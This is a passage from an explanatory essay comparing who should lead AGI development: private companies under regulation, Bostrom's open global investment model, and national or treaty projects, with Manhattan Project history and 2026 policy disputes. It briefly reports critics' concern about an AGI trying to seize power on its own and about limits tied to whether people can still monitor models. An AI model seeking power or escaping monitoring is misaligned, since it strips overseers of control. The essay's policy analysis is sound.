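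A sincere leader could also find it hard to stop. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, a 2023 post by the LessWrong writer Raemon, explains why. The warning signs may be subtle, and managers tend to overlook ones that would force them to abandon a major plan. Idle staff worry about losing their jobs, and researchers who disagree with the pause can take their knowledge to a less careful rival. The post describes a hospital group that appeared to take about eight years to reduce its rate of serious accidents, even though hospital staff already want to avoid killing patients. A developer that plans to become careful only when its models become dangerous may therefore start too late. Its staff should know in advance what they would do during a pause and accept the reasons for it.

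Accountability depends on who makes the final decision, so a safety group that can only advise would not meet this criterion. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can override it. Saunders objected to this arrangement while he worked there, and the Future of Life Institute was still asking OpenAI to change it in July 2026.

### Where the tests conflict

Secrecy helps a project pass the security test but makes accountability harder. Yudkowsky wants research so tightly closed that even some staff don't know what others are doing. Saunders would set an extremely high bar for keeping a legislature uninformed, and would want specific intelligence about a threat rather than a general fear that enemies might find out. During the Manhattan Project, Congress knew little about the bomb. The physicist Leo Szilárd and other scientists signed a petition asking President Truman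 to give Japan a chance to accept stated surrender terms before using the bomb. The petition never reached Truman, and the general in charge of the project looked for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law.

One compromise is to give selected legislators and inspectors security clearance. This provides weaker accountability than open scrutiny, because the public would have to trust a small group whose work it couldn't see. Governments can also debate hypothetical cases years in advance without revealing what any project has achieved.

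Speed also conflicts with consent. Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence could lead to great advances in medicine, so people alive today may care a lot about whether it arrives in their lifetimes. Asking billions of people for permission would take time. Giving them a share of the gains compensates them for the risk, but it isn't the same as asking them, and some would refuse any offer. This conflict would ease if governments could slow development enough for ordinary political decisions to keep up, an option Bostrom and colleagues also allow.

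A safe lead is hard to combine with dispersed power. A project two years ahead of its rivals can stop for six months without being overtaken, while one two weeks ahead probably can't. But the same lead could let the project's owners dominate everyone else. Forethought lists abuse of power among the disadvantages of a centralised project compared with regulated private companies. MacAskill proposes one project with control divided among several democracies. This protects the lead only if the partners can make decisions quickly, and he acknowledges that more bureaucracy could make the project fall behind.

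### A worked example

Because the tests conflict, the choice of leader depends on how much weight each gets. Suppose a company and a treaty organisation both want to lead. The scores below, out of 10, are invented. The first set of weights might suit someone who mainly fears that a reckless rival will build AGI first, and the second might suit someone who mainly fears concentrated power.

| Test | Company | Treaty organisation | Weight if rivals are the main fear | Weight if concentrated power is the main fear |
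|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | 9 | 4 | 25% | 5% |
| Safety practice | 6 | 6 | 15% | 15% |
| Security | 7 | 5 | 20% | 10% |
| Ability to pause | 3 | 7 | 5% | 15% |
| Accountability | 4 | 7 | 5% | 20% |
| Legitimacy | 3 | 8 | 5% | 15% |
| Shared benefit | 4 | 8 | 5% | 15% |
| Feasibility | 9 | 3 | 20% | 5% |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives the company 7.05 and the treaty organisation 5.00 under the first set of weights. Under the second set, the company gets 4.80 and the treaty organisation 6.60, so the two people could agree on every fact about both bodies and still choose differently.

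If a leader must score at least 5 on each of safety practice, security and ability to pause, the company is disqualified because it scores 3 on ability to pause. The treaty organisation then wins under both sets of weights. If a leader must also score at least 5 on technical capability, the treaty organisation is disqualified too, and neither body may lead until it improves.

Minimums also change which weaknesses a candidate has reason to fix. If the company raised its ability to pause from 3 to 5, its average under the first set of weights would rise by only 0.1. With the three original minimums, the same improvement would move it from disqualified to first place.

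A minimum makes sense for a criterion when strength on the others can't make up for failing it. A generous plan for sharing the gains is of little use if a thief copies the weights and removes the safeguards. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if a project with strict staff screening merges with one without it, the combined project is only as secure as the weaker one because it includes unscreened people. Rost also treats each of his six conditions as necessary, though he concedes that real institutions don't meet them all perfectly. But minimums that are too strict could exclude every careful candidate without stopping a careless one from building AGI.

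The choice between averaging grades and requiring minimums affects real rankings too. The Future of Life Institute averages its grades, and Anthropic came first in July with a C+ overall. But it got a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems. If the institute required at least a C in that area, all nine companies would fail.

Scores for existing and proposed bodies should also be read differently. A company has a record, including its broken promises, but a treaty organisation that exists only on paper has none. Its high scores for accountability and pausing are therefore predictions, and a cautious judge would lower them. Its low score for feasibility is also uncertain, because a crisis could quickly change what governments will accept. MacAskill gives this possibility as a reason to work out the details of an international project now.

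### Whether character matters more

One objection is that a leader's character may matter more than the organisation's design. A wise leader might run a badly designed organisation well, and a reckless one could ruin a good design. Anthropic and xAI are both American companies, but the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ and xAI an F, so the type of organisation doesn't determine how it behaves. Yudkowsky's list supports the objection. He knew of no instructions that would give a project the right alignment mindset, and thought that in practice the project would have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares, with the researcher Paul Christiano as a possible alternative.

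The main objection to judging a project by the character of the people who run it is that institutions outlast the people in them. In 2017 Yudkowsky worried that Elon Musk could sway OpenAI's board. Musk left the board a few months later, in February 2018. Anyone who had judged OpenAI by the character of its board would soon have had to reassess it. An AGI project could likewise go through several leaders before it finished.

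Institutions also affect who stays and who gets promoted. Saunders reports that many, perhaps all, of the OpenAI staff who spoke up against releasing models in its highest risk category later left. Departing employees risked losing shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company, under agreements that OpenAI retreated from after public and internal pressure. Saunders is a critic who resigned, and people leave companies for many reasons. But an organisation that penalises dissent will probably end up with fewer dissenters, even if its founders were open-minded.

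Even Cincinnatus, a famous example of good character, had institutional support. The Roman Senate made him dictator in 458 BC, and he dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. Rost notes that the office had a six-month limit and that a dictator who tried to stay on faced political consequences. Where such limits have weakened, leaders have tended to keep their emergency powers.

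MacAskill's case for a coalition also takes character into account. He thinks few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a group of them is safer than whichever one happens to govern a single country. Good rules still need people willing to enforce them, and a project's leaders will make many decisions that no rule covers. Anyone who puts character first therefore has good reason to ask how each kind of body chooses its leaders and who can remove them.

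## The case for private companies under public rules

Companies run every publicly known frontier AI project, so the simplest answer to who should lead is to leave them in charge and regulate them. Supporters of this view need only believe that a company answerable to customers, investors and a regulator would do better than the available alternatives, even if companies aren't especially virtuous.

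### Competition and an independent regulator

The companies already have the researchers and the investors. A new public project would have to hire many of the same people and pay for its own compute, which would take time. Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, describes markets as a process of discovery in which firms try different ideas and competition shows which ones work. He argues that if the state co-owned AI systems, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and a developer with a better idea might lose to one with better political connections. He objects to partial state ownership as well as full nationalisation, and would rather deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply generally.

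A state that doesn't own the developer is also freer to regulate it. A government that depended on an AI company's profits would lose money whenever it blocked one of the company's models. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a related conflict, because it had to both promote and regulate the nuclear power industry, until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate agency. Private ownership reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because a government that buys its best AI from a company also has reasons to keep that company's models available.

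Competition is a weaker safeguard against the gravest risks. Customers notice a high price or a wrong answer, but they can't see how carefully a developer tested for rare dangerous behaviour, and the victims of an accident may never have been customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this effect a "Race to the Top". His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he accepts that commercial pressure also pushes companies to cut corners. That pressure appears to be strong, since four leading developers, including Anthropic, have weakened or dropped their pledges to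 pause. The serious versions of the case for companies therefore include binding public rules.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out one such version in detail. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that AGI should come from companies whose shares are open to buyers worldwide, under a host government's rules. He calls this open global investment (OGI) and regards the present situation as a rough approximation of it. In his fullest example, a single American company, "AGI Corp", takes the lead:

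1. AGI Corp sells shares to the public around the world. Foreign governments may buy them too, including America's rivals, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities that work for all of humanity also hold a significant portion.
2. The shares come in classes that earn the same profit but carry different numbers of votes. Anyone could buy the lowest class. The higher classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with the highest going to founders and other key parties.
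3. The American government promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Ideally, it puts these promises into laws and treaties.
4. The company places many of its data centres abroad, so that no government could seize everything at once. It could also give several countries cryptographic keys to the data centres in the United States, which would stop running if, say, two thirds of those countries withheld their approval.
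5. The American government keeps its power to regulate. It can block the release of an unsafe product, vet technical staff, and halt work on more advanced models until the company meets safety and security standards.
6. Cooperating governments help AGI Corp to get well ahead, for example with subsidies and with rules that hold back its competitors. The company may also buy up rivals.

The last step applies only to the one-company version, which Bostrom calls OGI-1. In OGI-N, several companies compete, much as they do now. He doesn't choose between the two.

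The third and fifth steps are in tension. A long ban on AGI Corp's best model could cost shareholders as much as a seizure would, so investors would need a way to tell a genuine safety order from a disguised confiscation. The fourth step adds a security risk, because each additional site that holds the model weights gives thieves another target. Bostrom would therefore spread the data centres only as far as security allowed.

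He gives three reasons for the model. First, it relies on property law, which is older and better tested than any institution governments might invent for AGI. Second, it gives powerful people in many countries a financial reason to protect the project, and offers rival states a share of the profits instead of racing or sabotage. Third, it is feasible because it requires only modest changes to what companies and governments already do.

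In a later version of the paper, Bostrom supports the first reason with history. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but Congress ended the cooperation in 1946. A later act of Congress can override even a ratified treaty in American courts. By contrast, the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. But the government could still lawfully take control of AGI Corp from its owners if it paid them, and a court might set the price before anyone knew what AGI was worth.

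### Compared with the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom compares OGI with three kinds of public project, including a "Manhattan Project for AGI" owned by the American government. That project would need a great deal of public money, and the security services would run it in secret. Under OGI, private investors could fund the work, and a dangerous step would need the agreement of both the company and the government, while a state project would need only the government's.

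The second model is CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and run together. An AGI project like it could be fairer than a national one and more acceptable to other great powers. Bostrom doubts that it could keep secrets with staff from all over the world, or keep up with companies. It also wouldn't end rival projects unless every capable country agreed to ban them.

Intelsat is the closest of the three to OGI. It was a treaty organisation, based in Washington, that built a worldwide satellite network. Member countries held shares and earned a return on their money. Their votes depended on how much they invested and how much they used the system, but there was also a second body in which each country had one vote. Bostrom's main change is to also let private individuals and firms invest, because a host government might hesitate to seize a project in which its own political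 and business elites had a stake. He concedes that other countries might see an official partnership of governments as more legitimate than an American company. They would also have a financial reason to prefer it, since most of the tax on AGI Corp's profits would go to the United States.

### Is share ownership more equal than nationalisation?

Bostrom argues that an AGI project owned by one country would be more unequal than one traded on the stock market, although the stock market might seem to favour the rich. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

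He assumes that all Americans, about 4.2% of the world's people, hold equal stakes in a national project and nobody else holds any. To find the Gini coefficient, line up the world's population from the smallest stake to the largest and plot the running total. The line stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people, then climbs straight to 100%. The area under it is a triangle with base 0.042 and height 1, or 0.021. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice that area:

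1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958, or about 0.96

Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership has a Gini coefficient between 0.90 and 0.92. He starts from 0.89 for the world's wealth and raises it because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but about 35% of all wealth. On these figures, worldwide share ownership is slightly more equal than ownership under American nationalisation would be.

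The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the size of the country. With equal stakes, the coefficient is 1 minus the owners' share of world population, so any group with more than about 10% of the world's people would beat Bostrom's estimate for shares. The United States and the European Union together have roughly 10%, so a joint project would be about level with OGI. China alone has about 17%, so a Chinese national project would score 0.83. The calculation is therefore a much stronger argument against ownership by one medium-sized country than against public ownership in general.

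The Gini coefficient also doesn't show where the inequality lies. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so if they held the whole project in equal stakes, no 1% of the world's people could hold more than 24% of it. The richest 1% already own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger part of its shares. OGI would thus give something to many more people, but it would also give more to those at the very top. Someone who mainly fears a small ruling group might prefer equal American stakes, despite their higher Gini coefficient.

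The estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 describes ownership of all the world's shares. Ownership of a particular AI company could be far more concentrated, because its founders and early investors start with large holdings and outsiders can buy only what the company or its existing owners sell.

Shareholders' control also depends on how many votes their shares carry. In Bostrom's illustration, the three classes carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. The table applies those votes to a company with invented numbers of shares.

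| Class | Number of shares | Part of the profits | Votes per share | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 90% | 1 | 31% |
| B | 99 million | 9.9% | 10 | 34% |
| C | 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 35% |

Founders who held all the class C shares would get a thousandth of the profits but more than a third of the votes. Even where every share has one vote, ordinary investors often leave the voting to fund managers. Bostrom notes that three of them, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. He compares them to elected representatives, but the comparison is loose because few people choose a pension fund for how it votes. His figure for nationalisation is just as idealised, because it depends on every American having equal influence over a secret government project.

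Taxes could move the comparison either way. Bostrom expects them to favour OGI, because governments in many countries would tax their own shareholders and spend the money on public services. But the host country would collect most of the tax on the company itself. If it took half of the profits and spent them only on its own citizens, half of the gains would be distributed as they would be under nationalisation. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a national project could share its gains through foreign aid or cheap access to its models. Bostrom's stronger argument is the simpler observation that an American state project would give 95.8% of the world's people no ownership.

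### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Bostrom posted the paper for online discussion in 2025 and said he was offering the model for comparison rather than out of strong conviction. One reader, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, objected that OGI would reward founders and early backers for increasing the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom answered that these people had acted under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax them more heavily, such as by an extra 10% on incomes above a trillion dollars, but a rate close to 100% would amount to confiscation and break the model.

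Another reader thought that foreign governments could no longer trust any American guarantee under President Trump. Bostrom called this an overstatement and pointed out that foreigners were still buying American assets. He added that if they trusted American property law more than other American promises, that was a reason to build on property law. The reader replied that he held American assets himself without trusting the country. Buying a share that one can sell tomorrow requires much less trust than giving up a national AGI programme, so Bostrom's evidence doesn't fully answer the objection.

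Others thought the paper proposed little more than letting companies do as they liked. They said it had no plan for a company that tried to seize power with its AGI, or for an AGI that tried to seize power on its own. Bostrom replied that a company and its host government could each refuse to proceed, and that every model for developing AGI carried the danger of an AGI acting on its own. A researcher who works on plans to halt AI development disagreed with the second point, arguing that a ban on superintelligence would address that danger directly. Bostrom's paper compares ways of building AGI and takes no position on whether to build it.

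Another objection was that OGI depends on reliable courts and property rights, which investors can't count on in China. Bostrom said that a Chinese version would, by definition, give foreign investors such protection. Weak property rights would therefore make that version less likely but no less desirable. This reply keeps the definition consistent, but OGI would still be of little use if a Chinese company took the lead under present conditions.

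One critic also warned that this temporary arrangement could become permanent. Bostrom intends OGI only for the period before full superintelligence, which might require governments to redesign much of society. By then, AGI Corp could be the most valuable company in history. Its widespread ownership, which protects it from seizure, would also make it hard to reform, because investors in every capital would lose from any change.

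### The rules that the companies propose

Bostrom leaves the content of the host government's rules outside his paper. Two of the leading companies made detailed suggestions in 2026.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), OpenAI asks Congress to build on safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would have to assess severe risks, publish their safety plans, hire an independent auditor every year, report serious incidents and protect their model weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, would evaluate the most capable ones before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Once in place, the national system would override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI calls this route "reverse federalism",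 and Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, presents it as the groundwork for a US-led global framework.

Anthropic would give the government more power over releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aeroplanes. He argues that developers should have to put their models through testing and auditing, and that models that fall short of high safety standards should be kept off the market or withdrawn. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that, under a confidential draft from October, a model could be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This kind of threshold suits cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it works less well for a gradual concentration of power, which might not cause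 any sudden loss that an evaluator could count.

Amodei's November essay proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limits would require a developer to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days. Amodei rejects a general pause as both infeasible and undesirable.

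Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which could grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment. Critics find this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might reach the capabilities he fears. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

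Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* accepts that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

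OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, an idea its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A score of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The measure gives regulators a single number, but it can miss skills that a model gains in later training or from the tools it uses. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

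Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, contrasts the two November proposals by saying that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI improves, and Altman and Brockman with how much smarter than people it becomes. A developer could therefore break either Amodei's speed limit or OpenAI's limit without breaking the other. For example, one that improved its models slowly could satisfy a waiting period and still pass OpenAI's limit.

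The companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI's June framework would replace state laws on frontier safety with one national standard. Lotz reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to protect the public serve the firms they regulate. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this accusation against Amodei's November plan, according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Critics had already accused Anthropic of capture by September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company argues for well-considered regulation despite such accusations and has tried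 to put prudence before profit. Outsiders can't check this claim about motive, so the content of the proposals is better evidence.

Some of that content supports the suspicion, especially in OpenAI's June framework. The framework would free the company from stricter state laws, and under it an understaffed evaluator could not delay a release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the framework came out the same week Altman met congressional leaders. Audits and reports also cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one. However, OpenAI would apply its mandatory evaluations only to the most capable models, and it says the rules should not lock today's industry structure into law.

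The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It would most hurt the company with the best model, which would gain the most from using that model in research. Chinese developers would not have to wait unless their own government made them, and the 90-day wait is about as long as Anthropic's current lead over Moonshot AI. But equal waits for all American developers would make it harder for a newcomer to overtake the leaders in a burst of rapid progress. The rule could still make the public safer even if it benefits the companies that proposed it.

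Congress may soon have to judge these proposals. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and their leaders have called for an AI bill. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may resist. Legislators could guard against regulatory capture by having people with no stake in the companies set the thresholds, and by giving evaluators enough money and staff to finish before a release.

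## The case for a national government

Some people think a national government should lead an AGI project itself instead of regulating the companies that do. Their security argument is that AGI could decide the outcome of a war, so only a state can guard it against foreign spies and only a state has the right to command it. Their public ownership argument is that anything so powerful and profitable should be accountable to voters.

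The arguments for military control and for public ownership require different kinds of organisation. A government that wants military control can leave a developer's shares in private hands, as it does with the makers of fighter jets, but it will want a great deal of secrecy. A government that acts as owner on the public's behalf needs the shares or the profits, and voters can judge how well it manages them only if much of the work is open.

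### AGI as a military asset

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the security argument its best-known form in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and would speed up AI research enough to produce superintelligence soon afterwards. A country that got superintelligence a few months before its rivals might be able to disable their weapons, including nuclear ones. Rivals would therefore try hard to steal the model weights, and Aschenbrenner thought no start-up could keep out a major power's intelligence service. He also doubted that a company should command a weapon as powerful as superintelligence, and compared the idea to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

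The essays were a forecast as much as a recommendation. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He predicted that the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and the core researchers would move to a secure facility. He thought the government's relationship with the companies might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and that it wouldn't have to own them.

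In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. By AGI it meant systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. The programme would have consisted largely of paying private companies, since the commission wanted the government to offer multi-year contracts to AI companies, cloud providers and data centre firms. It also wanted AI supplies to have the highest priority in defence orders.

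Congress has not created such a programme. The White House compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when launching it in 2025, but building AGI is not one of the mission's goals. When an interviewer asked Trump on 28 September 2026 whether he would nationalise the leading developers, he said no (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

The state has nevertheless moved closer to the companies, as Aschenbrenner expected. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from June that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, and says that Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The essay argues that formal nationalisation is still far off, but that who decides when a model is safe to release already matters more than who owns the company.

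Aschenbrenner's case for government control is weaker on preventing the theft of AI secrets than on who should command the technology. A government can give a private developer guarded sites, staff vetting and help against spies without running the project. Governments also lose their own secrets. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools that came from the NSA, and attackers used one of them to spread the WannaCry virus around the world. But if a model could disable another country's weapons, few people would want a company's chief executive to decide when to use it.

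### How the Manhattan Project worked

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 under General Leslie Groves. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. The government owned the plants, but companies and universities did most of the work. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, a subsidiary of Kodak ran one of the uranium plants in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb. A government AGI project could likewise use companies' staff while the state decided what they built and who could use it.

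Very few elected officials knew what the project was for. The War Department hid its costs under vague headings in the Army's budget. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and two colleagues told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the bomb, and a few senators learned of it later that year. These legislators helped pass the funding without explaining it to their colleagues.

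Harry Truman nearly found out about the atomic bomb in 1943, when he led a Senate committee investigating waste in military spending. Its staff had begun to ask about the Hanford plant, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked Truman to leave it alone, and he agreed. Truman became vice president in January 1945, but President Roosevelt still did not tell him about the bomb. Roosevelt died on 12 April, and Truman got his first full briefing on 25 April, about fifteen weeks before the United States bombed Hiroshima. The previous vice president, Henry Wallace, had known since 1941, so a vice president's access depended on whether the president chose to share the secret.

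Soviet intelligence knew more about the atomic bomb than Vice President Truman did. In February 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier an account of the plutonium bomb. Secrecy had kept the project from Truman and most of Congress, but not from the foreign power that Groves worried about most.

A secret AGI project could leave a new president in Truman's position, with a few weeks to understand a nearly finished system and only its builders to explain it. Unlike Truman's decision whether to drop the bomb, overseeing AGI would require the president to keep deciding what to train it to do, who may use it and how far to trust it.

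Congress changed the arrangement after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the work to a civilian commission and required it to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed". A law for an AGI project could do the same before the work began. It could also guarantee briefings to the vice president and give an inspector with technical staff the right to see the models. Groves's project had no such rules because the president set it up under wartime powers, and a government that started an AGI project in a crisis might use emergency powers in the same way.

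### Public ownership

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% levy on large AI companies, payable to the government in shares. According to Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Sanders argues that citizens should share in the wealth because AI companies built their models from the work of the nation's and the world's creators. A Chinese summary of a Reuters report, 凤凰网's *消息称美国政府与Anthropic尚未商议政府入股该公司一事* (2026), adds that the government could appoint directors. The plan would therefore give the public income and a say in how the companies behave. But the pressure to rush would remain, because the companies would still have to compete for customers and the Treasury would gain from their profits.

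The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose a more complete change in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They would have the government take over the two companies only if investors gave up on them. They think this might happen because new models lose their value within months, the best models are much alike, and Chinese competitors give similar ones away.

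Schneier and Sanders's plan would split each AI company in two. The researchers would work in public bodies modelled on national laboratories, with Congress overseeing them. Local or regional utilities would own the data centres and charge regulated prices, as water companies do. Investors and executives would get no generous payout, and pay would follow civil service scales. Schneier and Sanders point to Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, which already run public AI laboratories.

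These laboratories would not lead an AGI project. Schneier and Sanders call AGI a "fanciful and anti-social goal" and want the state to provide useful, open models as a public service. If investors kept funding AGI elsewhere, the public laboratories might have little influence over who built it first. The plan also depends on a market collapse that had not happened by December.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in late October, Spencer Ackerman (2026) argued that the companies' owners can't be trusted whether or not their warnings about AI are true. If staff at the companies believe that AI might kill everyone, they are risking other people's lives, and if they don't believe it, they are misleading investors. The public can't see inside the companies to find out which is true.

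Many readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout. Some were thinking of France, which paid shareholders large sums when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. Three days later he replied that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. He regards the issue as one of sovereignty and thinks the people must win.

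Ackerman complains that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state, but confiscation would give the companies' models to the government that runs the security state. Schneier and Sanders partly avoid this problem. Public ownership gives voters control only if they can watch and replace the owner.

### Steps short of ownership

A government can gain much of the control it wants without buying or seizing a company. In soft nationalisation, it gradually increases its control over private developers through contracts, rules, orders and oversight. The table lists the main steps in rough order of strength.

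| Step | What the government gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Influence over the terms on which it uses a model | The Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic |
| Export controls | The power to keep a model from foreigners, and in practice from the public | The controls on Mythos and Fable in June 2026 |
| Security clearances | A say in who may do secret work and what they may publish | The loss of Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954, which ended his role as a government adviser on nuclear weapons |
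| Embedded officials | Early knowledge of what a company is building | The evaluators in the draft SAFE AI Act |
| Orders under the DPA | Information, and priority for defence orders | President Biden's 2023 order that developers share safety test results |
| Equity | Part of the profits, and votes if the shares carry them | A 10% stake in Intel |
| Seizure | The company's property, though not its staff | President Wilson's takeover of the railways in 1917 |

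How much control a government gets from owning shares in a company depends on the terms. The US government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so its 10% stake brings it money but little control. Its single "golden share" in US Steel pays nothing but lets it veto decisions such as moving production abroad. A small stake in an AI company could give officials less power than a well-targeted export control.

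A government can come close to running a company by taking several steps together. Suppose a developer sells mainly to the military, its best researchers need clearances, officials attend its training runs, and it needs permission to release a model. Its shareholders would still own it, but they could do little that the government opposed.

The Cairo Review essay expects the United States to move in stages: first information about new models, then a say over releases, and then secure facilities and classified work. It describes four events that could push Washington further:

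- a model crosses a widely recognised danger line, for example in hacking or biology
- officials learn too late about a major training run or release
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models
- China makes a breakthrough, or a rival combines frontier models with its weapons in a way that threatens the American lead.

Mythos was an early case of the first, because Anthropic itself judged the model too dangerous for general release.

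### What the law allows

The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it seizes, and courts usually set the amount at market value. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, which is more than four times the $200 billion research portfolio that Congress manages, by Schneier and Sanders' figures. Their plan largely avoids this expense, because a company that investors had abandoned would be cheap to buy.

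Ackerman's plan would probably fail in court. The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition property, with compensation, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. The act now works mainly through priority orders, incentives and demands for information. A president can't simply claim the missing power either. When Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he needed authority from Congress.

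Congress could pass a new law, and it has allowed temporary control before. During the First World War, it guaranteed railway owners their average earnings from earlier years, and the government returned the lines in 1920. A similar arrangement for AI would need a way to estimate the earnings of companies that mostly lose money and might soon be worth far more.

A government must pay for property it takes, but it usually owes a developer nothing for blocking a dangerous model, even if the developer loses a great deal of money. Officials therefore have a financial reason to prefer safety rules and other steps short of ownership. These steps have legal limits too, since the government must follow the procedures in each statute and may not punish a company for its opinions.

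Legal limits may also matter less in an emergency. In the essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who worked at a frontier developer, assumes that a government will rewrite the rules if it thinks the stakes are high enough. On that assumption, the main obstacles to a takeover are practical.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used its power as a customer to try to change Anthropic's terms, which barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

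In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" clauses into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such terms. His department also threatened to use the DPA to force the company to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, and officials ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Trump banned the products across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

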